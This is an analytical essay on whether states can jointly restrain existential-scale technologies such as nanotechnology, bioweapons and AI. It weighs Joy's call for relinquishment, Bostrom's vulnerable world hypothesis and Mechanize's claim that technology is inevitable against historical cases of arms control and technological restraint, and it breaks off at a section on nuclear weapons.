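# Whether global oversight of dangerous technology is feasible in a nationalistic and polarized world

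## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer

Global oversight of a technology means any arrangement by which states jointly watch, limit or forbid it. These arrangements range from governments exchanging information, the weakest form, to an international body owning the dangerous materials, the strongest. States have tried forms of oversight on poison gas, submarines, warships and nuclear weapons, sometimes with success. Bill Joy, a computer scientist and cofounder of Sun Microsystems, wanted something broader. In his *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), he proposed that humanity relinquish the most dangerous technologies of the new century before anyone had finished building them.

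He was thinking of genetic engineering, robotics, and nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. Their products might copy themselves, and small groups might one day misuse them without large factories or rare materials. He rejected settling space as a solution because it would leave most people behind and the danger might follow the settlers. He also rejected shields, such as a nanotechnological "immune system" for the biosphere, because they could attack the biosphere. The remaining option was to limit development, "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge."

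Joy saw a hopeful precedent in the United States' unilateral decision to stop developing biological weapons, which it made after concluding that the weapons, though hard to create, would be easy for others to copy. But his larger plan began "If we could agree, as a species," and his essay explains why humanity should agree much better than it explains why rival governments would. He thought verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, was difficult but solvable, and he expected to build on the regime for biological weapons. But as *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out, the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification regime, so there was less to build on than he implied.

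In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas restated a question Joy had left open, whether it would be viable for people to delay or give up a powerful technology if protecting the long-term future required it. Where many countries could build the technology, the answer depends on what states will do, including states that distrust each other and are divided at home.

### Why one defector can be enough

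An existential-scale technology is one whose use, misuse or accident could kill a large part of humanity or permanently wreck civilization. "A large part" is vague, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives numbers for a related idea, the devastation of civilization. It defines this as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people (more than a billion today) or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Most of the weapons that states have successfully banned are far less destructive than that, so their history is only a partial guide to whether existential-scale technology can be controlled.

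Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. In the thought experiment, a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass are enough. Szilard wants to keep this secret, but he can't persuade colleagues to stop publishing without explaining why, which would spread the secret.

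He might have better luck than he could reasonably expect. President Roosevelt might believe him and ban nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories, and the Supreme Court might let the ban stand. Even then, the expelled students would guess at the reason, and some would guess right. Someone would publish in protest, or a spy would carry the secret abroad. Even if nothing ever leaked from the United States, physicists in other countries would make the same discovery on their own, so the American ban would only gain some time.

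Bostrom generalizes from this to the vulnerable world hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from acting, no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to that group, or over 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, one state that fails to police its laboratories endangers everyone, even if its reason is a principled respect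 for privacy.

A state can also defect knowingly. Bostrom imagines that the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, had calculated a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years to settle the matter. They would have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Hitler would not wait.

Bostrom calls the truth of his hypothesis an open question. The economist Robin Hanson, in a reply also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objected that nobody had produced a data series showing small groups becoming more destructive, and that extreme cases make poor guides to policy. These are fair objections to claims about how likely such technologies are, but they don't address the conditional claim that if one appears, national rules alone will not contain it.

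How much compliance an agreement needs depends on the technology, as Bostrom's own variations on his thought experiment illustrate. If building one small nuclear device took five semi-skilled people a whole year, the great majority of cities would probably survive. When damage builds up slowly, as with greenhouse gases, a few cheats are tolerable. Nine states hold real nuclear weapons, and civilization has so far survived. A treaty that nearly everyone keeps could therefore succeed for one technology and fail for another.

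### Degrees of oversight

States can do much less than Joy wanted and still be exercising oversight. Running roughly from the lightest measure to the heaviest, the degrees are these:

1. Exchange of information. States tell one another what they are building or testing, and promise nothing further.
2. Shared norms. States hold back by common understanding. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a study of past attempts to restrain weapons, count tacit restraint without any treaty as a genuine form of arms control, though a rare one.
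3. Limits on numbers. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let navies keep their warships but restricted how many, because the signatories wanted to avoid an expensive race.
4. A ban on use. The ban on permanently blinding lasers is an example, and one that Scharre and Lamberth judge to have worked remarkably well.
5. A ban on possession. States give up their stocks, as the parties to the treaties on land mines and cluster munitions did.
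6. A ban on development. Nobody may work towards the weapon at all. Nuclear test bans, which Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, lists among the main attempts to govern nuclear technology, go part of the way. Joy's relinquishment goes all the way and takes in some of the underlying research.
7. Inspection. Outsiders visit the sites where a violation would happen. Inspectors do this at declared facilities under the Chemical Weapons Convention.
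8. International ownership. An international agency takes over the dangerous work itself. The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed this for nuclear technology after the Second World War. It led to the Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations in June 1946 and which the United Nations never adopted.

The order is only rough, because inspection and ownership are different kinds of measures from the rest. They determine who checks compliance and who holds the technology, and states can add them to almost any limit or leave them out. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons both forbid possession, for example, but only the chemical one provides for inspection. Export controls also have no clear place in the order, because the countries that supply a technology agree to restrict other countries' access to it while keeping it themselves.

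In a closed deal, each side checks the other's compliance using only its own intelligence, such as satellites and spies. In an open deal, the sides cooperate on checking, for instance by admitting inspectors. Scharre and Lamberth observe that weapons a state can develop in secret, such as nuclear and chemical weapons, may need a formal verification regime, while national intelligence can be enough for others.

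Inspections open enough to prove compliance with an agreement may also reveal secrets that a rival can exploit, a problem known as the transparency–security trade-off. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) concludes that technology that improves monitoring does not always make arms control easier, because it can also improve espionage. The trade-off is worse for dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses, because inspectors also enter commercial sites. Joy anticipated this difficulty. He thought the problem of 1945 was simpler than his own because nuclear work divided fairly well into civilian and military parts and radioactivity was easy to measure.

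### Four meanings of "feasible"

People often mean different things when they call global oversight infeasible. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's *Political Feasibility* (2012) starts by roughly defining the feasible as what we could actually bring about. Silva's *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* (2019), which defends their account, explains its two main distinctions. The first is between hard constraints, such as the laws of nature, which rule an outcome out, and soft constraints, such as institutions, culture and other people's motives, which only make it less likely and which people can overcome. The second is between what is feasible now and what may become feasible later. For example, someone who knows no Portuguese cannot speak it fluently today, but may do so after studying it.

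Applied to agreements between states, this gives four separate questions.

An agreement is technically checkable if the parties could detect a serious violation in time to respond. It is politically attainable now if current governments, with the motives they actually have, would accept it. An agreement can be checkable without being attainable, as the ban on all nuclear tests shows. A nuclear explosion is hard to hide, but Joy reported in 2000 that the US Senate had rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and Vermeer still listed it in 2024 as signed but not in effect. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) also separates the two questions, studying how states check compliance and setting aside the other reasons negotiations could fail.

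An agreement may also be attainable after a foreseeable change, such as a new government, a better inspection method, or an accident that causes widespread fear. Almost any agreement is attainable after some change, so this claim is informative only if the person making it names the change and gives a reason to expect it.

Finally, an agreement is durable if it outlives the circumstances that produced it. Scharre and Lamberth describe early twentieth-century attempts to limit submarine warfare and the bombing of cities. States showed restraint at the start of war but abandoned it once they found how hard the rules were to follow in combat. Other agreements lasted until technology or politics changed. Scharre and Lamberth reasonably consider these partial successes worthwhile because they reduced harm while they lasted. Temporary success is less reassuring for an existential-scale technology,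 because the world might not recover from the first failure.

None of the four senses settles whether oversight would be a good idea. Bostrom himself warns that a world government captured by a pernicious ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) records an older worry, that successful arms control can make war more likely by weakening the restraint that a balance of power provides. Someone could accept both objections to oversight and still think it achievable.

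### Nationalism and polarization

Nationalism and polarization both make agreement look harder today, but in different ways. Nationalism here means putting national sovereignty and advantage above joint rules, so a nationalist government may refuse to sign a treaty, or sign only what serves it. Polarization means division between a country's parties so deep that one government may undo what the last one agreed to. Even if a polarized country's government is eager to sign, its partners have to wonder whether the country will keep the agreement after the next election. A country can have either problem without the other; a united, nationalist state, for example, might make few promises but keep them all.

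Joy attributes the failure of proposals for international control of nuclear energy after 1945 to American politics and internal distrust in some cases and to Soviet distrust in others. He follows the historian Richard Rhodes on the Baruch Plan. Rhodes thought that Bernard Baruch had doomed the plan by insisting on conventional sanctions, but also that Stalin would almost certainly have rejected it anyway. Internal distrust is milder than polarization, but the case shows how hard it is to tell afterwards which obstacle was decisive.

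### Two kinds of pessimism

Joy's critics answered him within months, and two of them gave different reasons for thinking relinquishment hopeless. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *Promise and Peril* (2000), called nanotechnology the inevitable result of a trend towards miniaturization throughout technology, with many separate projects pursuing it for many purposes. This is an early form of the inevitability claim, that someone will build a sufficiently useful technology whatever any government decides, so bans can only delay it. The philosopher Max More, in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), wrote that six billion people "do not and will not agree" to give up technologies with such benefits and such military uses, and that relinquishing them alone would mean disarming alone. Applied to governments, this becomes the naivety claim, that rival states will not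 make, or will not keep, agreements that limit a powerful technology.

Neither man kept strictly to one claim. Kurzweil also called relinquishment "economic suicide" for nations, which is a point about rivalry. But the claims are logically independent, so both, only one, or neither could be true.

| | Rival states can make and keep agreements | Rival states cannot (naivety claim true) |
|---|---|---|
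| Government decisions can stop the technology | Global oversight can work | The technology stays unbuilt only if every capable state has its own reasons to hold back |
| Someone builds it regardless (inevitability claim true) | States keep their word and the technology still arrives, through people they do not control | Bans fail on both counts, and what remains is defence and preparation |

"Easy nukes" belongs in the bottom left, because a student could still work out how to make the bomb with glass even if every government honoured a ban on nuclear physics. The American decision on biological weapons is evidence for the top row, since a government chose not to develop something it could have. It offers little evidence about the columns, because the United States did not make its decision conditional on anyone else's promise.

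Agreements may be worth something even in the bottom row. Bostrom points out that if every possible technology is bound to come, their timing can still matter, above all whether the protective ones arrive before the destructive ones. Like Joy's critics, he considers giving up technological development in general "exceedingly unpromising", but he thinks it sensible to forgo a few dangerous lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium. Kurzweil likewise accepted "fine-grained" relinquishment and endorsed a proposed guideline against building machines that can replicate in the wild, so much of the quarrel with Joy was over how broad a ban could be.

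### What counts as forgoing a technology

History can test both claims, but only through cases where someone decided not to develop, keep or use a technology that was within reach and offered a real advantage. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, a collection of case studies, uses a narrower definition, which covers actors who passed up substantial value because of harms that would not have fallen directly on themselves. That definition suits the question of whether moral concern can outweigh self-interest. If the question is whether states can leave a technology alone, selfish reasons should count too, including the American fear that biological weapons would spread to enemies.

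Five questions sort the strong cases from the weak.

A country has forgone a technology, such as the nuclear bomb, only if that technology was within its reach. Vermeer notes that dozens of states have had the ability to make or acquire nuclear weapons and that ten have done so, which means a good number did abstain. This test can be applied too strictly. Maas warns that once a state abandons a project, later observers tend to assume that it was never viable and that the state would otherwise have raced for it. Unbuilt technologies also leave few traces, so there are probably more cases than we know of.

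Many famous bans look like weaker evidence once we ask whether the banned weapon offered a real advantage. Scharre and Lamberth find that most successful bans covered weapons that were not particularly effective. *The Tragedy of Productivity* argues that chemical and biological weapons were unreliable and hard to control, so states gave up little by forgoing them. Scharre and Lamberth add that it would be too simple to conclude that states never give up anything useful.

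Giving up the only means to an important end is a much stronger sign of restraint than giving up a weapon that has a ready substitute. For example, states have banned weapons that leave fragments in the body which X-rays cannot detect. Armies lost nothing by the ban, because a bullet that leaves glass in a wound disables a soldier no better than an ordinary one.

A case is evidence that states will restrain themselves only if the state chose the limit itself. If suppliers refused to sell the parts or a victor imposed the terms, the case may instead show that outsiders can enforce a limit, which is useful to know when designing oversight.

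One test is whether a decision to forgo a technology has lasted. Maas distinguishes delay from restraint, which he defines as withholding a technology indefinitely. No case can prove that a decision will hold indefinitely, so we can only report how many years it has held and judge how much pressure it withstood in that time. A decision that held for ten years while a rival was building the weapon is stronger evidence of restraint than one that held for thirty years when nobody wanted it.

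## The argument that technology cannot be stopped

If technology cannot be stopped, it hardly matters whether governments can agree to limit it. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes the fullest recent case that it cannot. All three writers belong to Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the entire economy, and their immediate point is that AI will replace human workers instead of merely assisting them. They base this on a general claim about history, that humanity is less like a ship's captain than like a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way.

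The argument has four steps:

1. Inventions appear soon after their prerequisites do, and often several people make the same one independently.
2. Societies that have had no contact with each other arrive at the same basic technologies.
3. When a technology offers a quick, overwhelming advantage that nothing else can provide, whoever refuses it falls behind.
4. Bans on such a technology therefore delay it without preventing it.

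Barnett and colleagues use simultaneous discovery and convergence to argue that nobody designs the "tech tree", the order in which some inventions make others possible. They argue that competition then explains why societies use what they find. They say the claim holds "to a first approximation" and allow that governments may manage to delay a technology or regulate its use, but write that forgoing it entirely "seems to be beyond our capabilities".

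Both sides of this dispute have commercial interests, which is a good reason to check their examples closely. The Mechanize essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. The most detailed reply, *Technocalvinism*, is by Luke Drago, who cofounded Workshop Labs. His company is building the kind of AI he recommends as an alternative to full automation, models aligned to individual users.

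### What simultaneous discovery shows

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium, by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and running a current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed for the telephone on 14 February 1876. Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who thought that independent multiple discovery was "the dominant pattern" in science and that discoveries with a single discoverer were the ones that needed explaining. As a recent example, they estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and GPT-4 followed two years later.

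Kevin Kelly, one of the founders of *Wired*, has collected far more evidence of this kind. *Simultaneous Invention*, a post on his blog The Technium, cites the best-known list of multiple discoveries, 148 cases compiled by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas. His essay *Progression of the Inevitable* describes how the psychologist Dean Simonton merged this list with several others to get 1,546 cases, then counted how many had two discoverers, three, four and so on. The counts followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare chance events produce, which suggests that luck largely decided who found what. Kelly also cites a survey of 1,718 American scientists, in which 46 per cent believed that someone else had anticipated their work once or twice, and another 16 per cent said three times or more.

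*How Common Is Multiple Invention?* explains why these counts matter. If multiple invention is rare, progress may depend on a few exceptional people, and a second run of history could produce quite different technologies. If it is common, inventions come when conditions are right, and a second run would look much like the first. Kelly (2010) takes the second view, though he admits in *Progression of the Inevitable* that nobody can prove it without a time machine.

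So individual inventors do seem replaceable, but the lists include only discoveries that somebody made. Kelly argues that many multiples go unrecorded because scientists drop a problem when they see others working on it, work in secret, or never publish. He is probably right, but finding more second discoverers of things we already know about wouldn't help us learn about the things nobody discovered.

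Simonton's result gives a rough idea of how large that gap could be. If each available discovery has on average *m* independent discoverers, the Poisson distribution implies that nobody makes a share e^(−*m*) of them. Suppose that half of the discoveries people did make had more than one discoverer. Then *m* is about 1.26, and roughly 28 per cent of the available discoveries were not made. Someone may still make them a generation later. But if discovery is a matter of chance, we should expect some discoveries to be long delayed, as well as some to be made by several people independently.

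Some technologies have been developed or adopted only after long delays. Matthijs Maas's essay for Verfassungsblog mentions the flying shuttle, a weaving device that appeared in 1733, after people had been weaving for about five thousand years. In England, investors neglected mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The sawmill example counts against the view that bans are useless, because the mere belief in a ban was enough to deter investment.

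Also, nobody was trying to stop Hall, Héroult, Bell or Gray. Simultaneous discovery shows that one inventor's refusal achieves little, because another inventor will step in. An engineer who turns down a job at an AI company may therefore not change much. But a law binds every inventor in a country at once, and a treaty could bind those in many countries, so simultaneous discovery is far weaker evidence about what governments could do together.

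### Discovering something and using it

Kelly distinguishes two meanings of "inevitable" in The Technium's *Chosen, Inevitable, and Contingent*. In the trivial sense, an invention only has to exist once, and someone will eventually build almost anything that can be built. In the stronger sense, people must adopt it widely, with enough momentum that no passing social mood can divert it. Most inventions are inevitable only in the trivial sense, because they work badly or nobody wants them.

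Kelly's example is the picture phone. The German post office demonstrated working versions in 1938. AT&T showed one at the New York World's Fair in 1964 and installed some in the city's phone booths, but it never had more than about 500 subscribers and gave up ten years later. Forty-five years after the fair, Kelly was making video calls to his daughter in Shanghai but still doubted that they would become common. They have since become common, which supports his general case, but it took about eighty years from the German demonstrations.

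During the Second World War, six teams working in isolation (three in the United States and one each in France, Germany and the Soviet Union) found the four-factor formula, a key equation for working out when a nuclear chain reaction will sustain itself. Kelly recounts in *Progression of the Inevitable* that four of the teams treated it as mere theory, while two used it in their experiments and one of those two built the bomb. With six independent discoverers, the formula was very unlikely to stay unknown for long, but building a bomb also required a government willing to pay for it.

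A government's chance of stopping a technology after its discovery depends on how easily people can apply the discovery. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, building a bomb takes little more than the idea, so simultaneous discovery would defeat any ban. When the idea is only the start of a large industrial effort, a government has a long time between discovery and use to decide to stop.

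Some of Mechanize's critics on internet forums argued that one person can decide what happens at a critical moment. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be a false alarm. Had he followed protocol and passed it on, a nuclear war might have started. This is a good argument against fatalism about the use of weapons, but the missiles already existed, so Barnett and colleagues could accept the story and still claim that such weapons were bound to be built.

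### Do isolated societies converge?

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he met a civilization that had developed separately from his own for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues list what the two civilizations had in common, including irrigated farming, street grids, the concept of zero, currency, bureaucracies and standing armies. They infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, much as octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved camera-like eyes.

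They include the wheel among the things that separate civilizations all invented, but it is a poor example. Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable draught animals. Drago replies that people can push a handcart, and that the Incas, who did have llamas, loaded goods onto the animals' backs. The historian David Nye had already cited the missing wheel against Kelly in a 2011 review for American Scientist. Drago also cites technologies that people invented and then lost. The Greeks built a mechanical computer for astronomy in the second century BC, and nothing as complex appeared again until at least the fourteenth century AD. The recipe for Roman concrete was lost for nearly two thousand years.

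Barnett and colleagues can answer that they only claimed "roughly" the same technologies, and that the gaps close over a long enough period. One forum reply defended them with the example of movable type. Chinese printers had it centuries before Gutenberg, but it spread slowly because printing Chinese requires thousands of characters. Today people in both China and Europe use digital type, which handles either script. Drago anticipated this answer and called it unfalsifiable, since any missing technology might still turn up later. He also pointed out that it confuses adopting a technology through contact with inventing it independently. Mexico City has cars today because of contact with the rest of the world, which is no evidence that the Aztecs would have built carts if left alone.

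Part of the disagreement is about scale. The political scientist Allan Dafoe has argued that people who emphasize technology's power over society and people who emphasize society's choices about technology can both be right, depending mainly on how long a period of history they consider. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998), an attack on claims of inevitability, including Kelly's, notes that household refrigerators run on electricity and not natural gas because the electric power industry influenced consumers decades ago. That choice matters in a history of the appliance industry, but on a scale of centuries, people were going to have refrigerators either way. Kelly makes a similar concession when he says that the electric light bulb was inevitable but Edison's version, with its carbonized bamboo filament, was not.

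States that want to control a weapon usually work on the smaller scale, where it matters whether a rival has it in five years or fifty, and whether it takes a form that inspectors can count. Agriculture and writing appeared on several continents, but sometimes thousands of years apart, which is too loose a pattern for predicting what will happen within the life of a treaty. The Aztec comparison is also selective. The Spanish and the Aztecs met in Mexico rather than Spain because only the Spanish had ocean-going ships. If anything, the conquest supports the third step of the argument better than the second.

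### Who falls behind?

Dafoe called the mechanism behind the third step military–economic adaptationism. In his account, economic and military competition limit which combinations of technology and social organization can last. A state that adopts a useful technology grows richer or stronger, and its neighbours either adopt it too or lose influence and perhaps territory. Eventually the technology is everywhere, even if most people would have preferred to live without it. This mechanism supports the inevitability claim better than the record of simultaneous discovery does, because it explains use as well as invention and doesn't require anybody to want the outcome.

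The argument that technology cannot be stopped only works while there are competitors. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom writes that when one country stopped growing in the past, others carried on and eventually became able to invade it or force it to reform. Under a single world order, there would be no outsider to do this. Bostrom was describing the danger that a world government might stagnate permanently, but his point also implies that the pressure to adopt a technology comes from rivals who have it or may soon get it. If no rival is building it, a state that abstains does not fall behind.

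The fourth step does not follow from the third. The fact that a competitor loses by abstaining alone does not show that a ban would fail if all the serious competitors abstained together. That conclusion also requires the naivety claim, which is most of what makes the Mechanize argument persuasive. A reader who thinks rivals can sometimes make deals has little reason to accept the conclusion, at least for technologies that only states can build.

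Competitive pressure also changes in strength. *Technological Change and the International System* uses more than 90,000 observations of how fast countries adopted twenty key technologies between 1820 and 2009. It finds waves of faster and slower adoption, which it links to the distribution of power among states. Competition therefore varies with politics, so anyone who predicts that it will always overwhelm restraint must also make a prediction about politics.

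Competition rewards whatever makes a state stronger, and an existential-scale technology that destroys its owner along with everyone else does not. Over many rounds, competition would eliminate states reckless enough to build such technology, but there might be only one round. A government that underestimates the danger would still feel the full pressure to build it.

Barnett and colleagues give three examples of failed restraint besides nuclear weapons. Catholic monarchies tried to control the printing press through licensing and censorship, and Protestantism grew anyway. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers carried the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition, and the software spread over the internet within five years.

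Nobody in these cases tried to do without the technology. The monarchies licensed presses to have printing on their own terms, Britain wanted to keep its machines to itself, and the American government wanted encryption that it could read. Each government tried to keep an advantage while denying it to other people, who had good reason to resist. These cases are good evidence that designs leak, which any system of oversight has to plan for, but they are not evidence about rivals who agree to give up a technology together.

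### Is the claim testable?

Barnett and colleagues discuss two well-known technologies that societies have limited, nuclear power and human cloning. They set aside nuclear power because coal, gas and hydroelectric plants can do the same job nearly as cheaply. They concede that human cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample", but reply that cloning would take many decades to give anyone a competitive advantage and has been possible for only about one generation. They say the proper test is nuclear weapons, which have no substitute.

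Drago objects that they have quietly narrowed their claim. They first said that technologies emerge almost spontaneously once the conditions are in place, but ended by saying this only of technologies that give a decisive advantage. He adds that the narrower claim is circular, because whenever a society leaves a technology undeveloped, a defender can say that its advantage must not have been decisive.

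The first charge is fair, but narrowing a claim often improves it. A law about all technology is plainly false, and a law about the most powerful technologies is the one that matters for oversight. The circularity charge is more serious, though it applies to how people may use the claim rather than to the claim itself. Each exception that Barnett and colleagues make is reasonable on its own, and nobody disputes that nuclear power has substitutes. But they don't specify how large a technology's advantage must be, how quickly it must come, or how many years of abstention would count against the claim. Setting these thresholds in advance would make the claim an ordinary historical hypothesis. Without them, any case can be explained away as "too weak" or "too recent".

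The thresholds should also be based on what people believed at the time. Governments decide whether to build a weapon based on how valuable they expect it to be, and those expectations often turn out to be wrong. If generals thought a weapon would win wars and their government still turned it down, that is a case of restraint under pressure, even if the weapon later proved useless.

Drago's own counterexamples have a different weakness, which is that none of them involves anyone forgoing a technology with a large and unique advantage. He cites renewable energy, which governments subsidized for years before it could compete with coal; the race to the moon, which no market would have paid for; and modern AI, whose development he thinks early donors and unprofitable decisions brought forward by decades. All of these show that people can make a technology arrive earlier, and sometimes that a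 safer substitute can displace a harmful one. They count against the claim that humanity will develop technologies in roughly the same order regardless of its choices. Drago seems to accept that they don't show people giving up a technology entirely, since he describes talented people changing the inevitable by opening a new path, "not by totally abolishing a path".

His argument is weaker when he says that people who truly believed in inevitability would not bother to act, and compares Mechanize to Marx writing pamphlets for a revolution he thought certain. Barnett and colleagues believe that automation is coming and want it sooner, which is consistent, but wanting it sooner commits them to a view about the value of delay.

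### A more careful version

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture, a version of the argument that avoids many of these problems. It states that if scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease, humanity will obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide.

Unlike the Mechanize claim, Bostrom's is about capabilities, such as being able to fly or to destroy a city, rather than particular machines. It has no timetable and is explicitly conditional on research in general continuing. Bostrom also points out that obtaining a capability does not mean that anyone will use it in a particular way, or at all. The consequences may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and on the laws and institutions that exist when they do. One person who replied to Mechanize on the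 forum took a similar view of AI, accepting that automation would come but thinking it quite open who would own the machines and who would benefit.

Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a large box. How someone pours the sand determines where piles build up first, but with enough pouring the whole box fills. It fills because neglected technologies get easier to develop. Better instruments and a better general understanding may open an indirect route to a technology, or make the direct route so easy that even a tiny effort succeeds.

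This is the most troubling part of the argument for anyone who favours oversight, and it does not depend on rivalry. A ban that only has to restrain a few governments today may have to restrain thousands of laboratories in fifty years, because the forbidden work will have become cheap. The ban would survive only if enforcement improved at least as fast as evasion. Enforcement might keep pace, since technological progress also improves surveillance, and Bostrom expects in his shorter essay that the ability to keep track of what is going on in the world will increase dramatically.

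Bostrom does not claim to know that the conjecture is true, and he gives two ways it could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too hard to achieve with any amount of effort. Or people might never develop some technology that they could have developed, even though research continues elsewhere. The second possibility describes a permanently successful ban, so using the conjecture to argue that permanent bans are impossible would assume the conclusion. The conjecture is a guess about how such bans will turn out, and the evidence for it has to come from actual cases.

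### What a delay is worth

Mechanize concludes that the only real choice is whether to speed up development or wait for others to do so. Even if the fourth step is correct and every ban eventually fails, that conclusion follows only if delay achieves nothing worthwhile.

Kelly similarly regards bans as in effect postponements, according to *Technology is both constructive and destructive* (2011). A review, *Kelly's What Technology Wants*, adds that he expects most bans to be gone by the next technological cycle, and that he would rather see people test new technologies, watch them closely and redirect the harmful ones. Another review, *What Technology Wants*, says he does borrow from the Amish the idea of holding back a new technology for a while to prepare for it better, but he doesn't think humanity as a whole can wait fifty or a hundred years.

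Suppose a ban has a constant 2 per cent chance of collapsing in any year. It will almost certainly collapse eventually, and has an 87 per cent chance of doing so within a century. But it would last fifty years on average, and would have an 82 per cent chance of lasting the ten years that the scientists needed in Bostrom's Manhattan Project thought experiment. Such a ban would only delay the technology, but that would be a terrible reason not to have it.

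The result also depends on the chance of collapse staying constant. The ban may never fail if that chance falls fast enough, because the taboo strengthens or inspections improve. If the chance rises, as Bostrom's point about neglected technologies suggests, the delay will be shorter than one would expect from the first years.

Advocates of oversight often want this kind of delay. In Verfassungsblog, Maas considers slowing or halting AI until there is overwhelming evidence that someone can control it. Even if the inevitability claim is true, it is an objection only to permanent restraint.

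Barnett and colleagues have a better reply. They expect automation to bring medical cures that would greatly extend billions of lives, so every year of delay would harm people. This is a serious concern, and in some cases it may outweigh the reasons for delay. But it is an argument about whether delay is desirable. Anyone who makes it accepts that people can speed up or slow down a technology enough to matter, and so cannot also claim that our choices make no difference.

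The belief that technology cannot be stopped risks becoming self-fulfilling. Nye warned in American Scientist that if people think technology forces its own progress, they will see little point in regulation. A 1998 essay in MIT Technology Review made the same complaint and referred to a law of self-fulfilling prophecy. The worry is especially plausible for governments, because a government that is sure its rival will build a weapon regardless has a strong reason to build it first, and the rival can reason the same way. Neither Nye nor the 1998 essay measures how often this has happened.

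### The cases nobody counts

Testing the claim requires counting how often people have built tempting technologies and how often they have chosen not to. Two errors bias this count in opposite directions.

The first is Maas's point that unbuilt technologies leave few traces. People remember the dangerous weapons that states built, but a proposal that states dropped may survive only in an obscure footnote, so anyone who judges by famous examples will underestimate how common restraint is.

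The opposite error is to count projects that would have failed anyway. Maas acknowledges that people seem to have abandoned some of the projects he lists because they thought the technology would not work, would cost too much, or would duplicate something they already had. Infighting or political instability ended others. The Soviet Union cancelled OGAS, an early plan for something like an internet, and France gave up on its hovertrains, a project in which members of the elite had conflicts of interest. These cases show that a technology won't necessarily be developed just because someone wants it, but they provide little evidence about whether a government would turn down a technology it badly wanted and believed would work.

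An invented example shows how badly the two errors can mislead. Suppose 100 technologies were tempting and workable, and people built 80 of them and deliberately gave up 20. If historians know about all 80 that were built but only 5 that were given up, restraint appears to occur about 6 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 20 per cent. If they also mistake 15 abandoned projects that were never workable for restraint, the figure rises to 20 per cent, which is correct only by luck. Nobody knows the real size of either error, so no percentage from a list of this kind deserves much trust.

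A better method would start from a list drawn up before the outcomes were known, such as the weapons a defence ministry's advisers thought promising in a given year, and follow every item on it. That would include the proposals that came to nothing, and the advisers' estimates would show which ones looked workable at the time. Until someone does this, a few closely documented cases are more useful than a long list of examples, because a historian can at least check whether the technology was feasible, who wanted it and why they stopped pursuing it.

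### Two versions, and how to refute them

The strong version of the inevitability claim is that if a technology offers a large, quick and unique advantage, someone will build and use it within a few decades of its becoming possible, whatever governments decide, separately or together. One good counterexample would refute this. Several states would have to be able to build the technology, and their own experts would have to think it offered a large, quick advantage that they could not get any other way. The states' records would have to show that all of them deliberately left it unbuilt or unused for several decades.

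Mechanize proposes nuclear weapons as a test of the argument, but they cannot settle the strong version by themselves, because somebody did build them. They can test a related claim that people often confuse with it, that *every* state able to get such a weapon will get it. Evidence against that related claim offers little reassurance when a single defector is enough to cause the harm.

The weak version is that as long as research in general continues and states keep competing, someone will eventually obtain most important capabilities, so a ban on any one of them only delays it. No finite stretch of history can strictly refute this claim, because it sets no deadline, but evidence can make it less likely. It would count against the claim if long-standing bans became easier to keep as they aged, with fewer states trying to evade them in each generation and the forbidden work remaining expensive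 and easy to detect. It would count in favour if the cost of cheating kept falling until a small laboratory could do what had once taken a government.

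## States that gave up nuclear weapons

In January 1946, five months after Hiroshima, the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out how the world could control atomic energy. Two months later, the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) proposed international ownership, the heaviest form of oversight.

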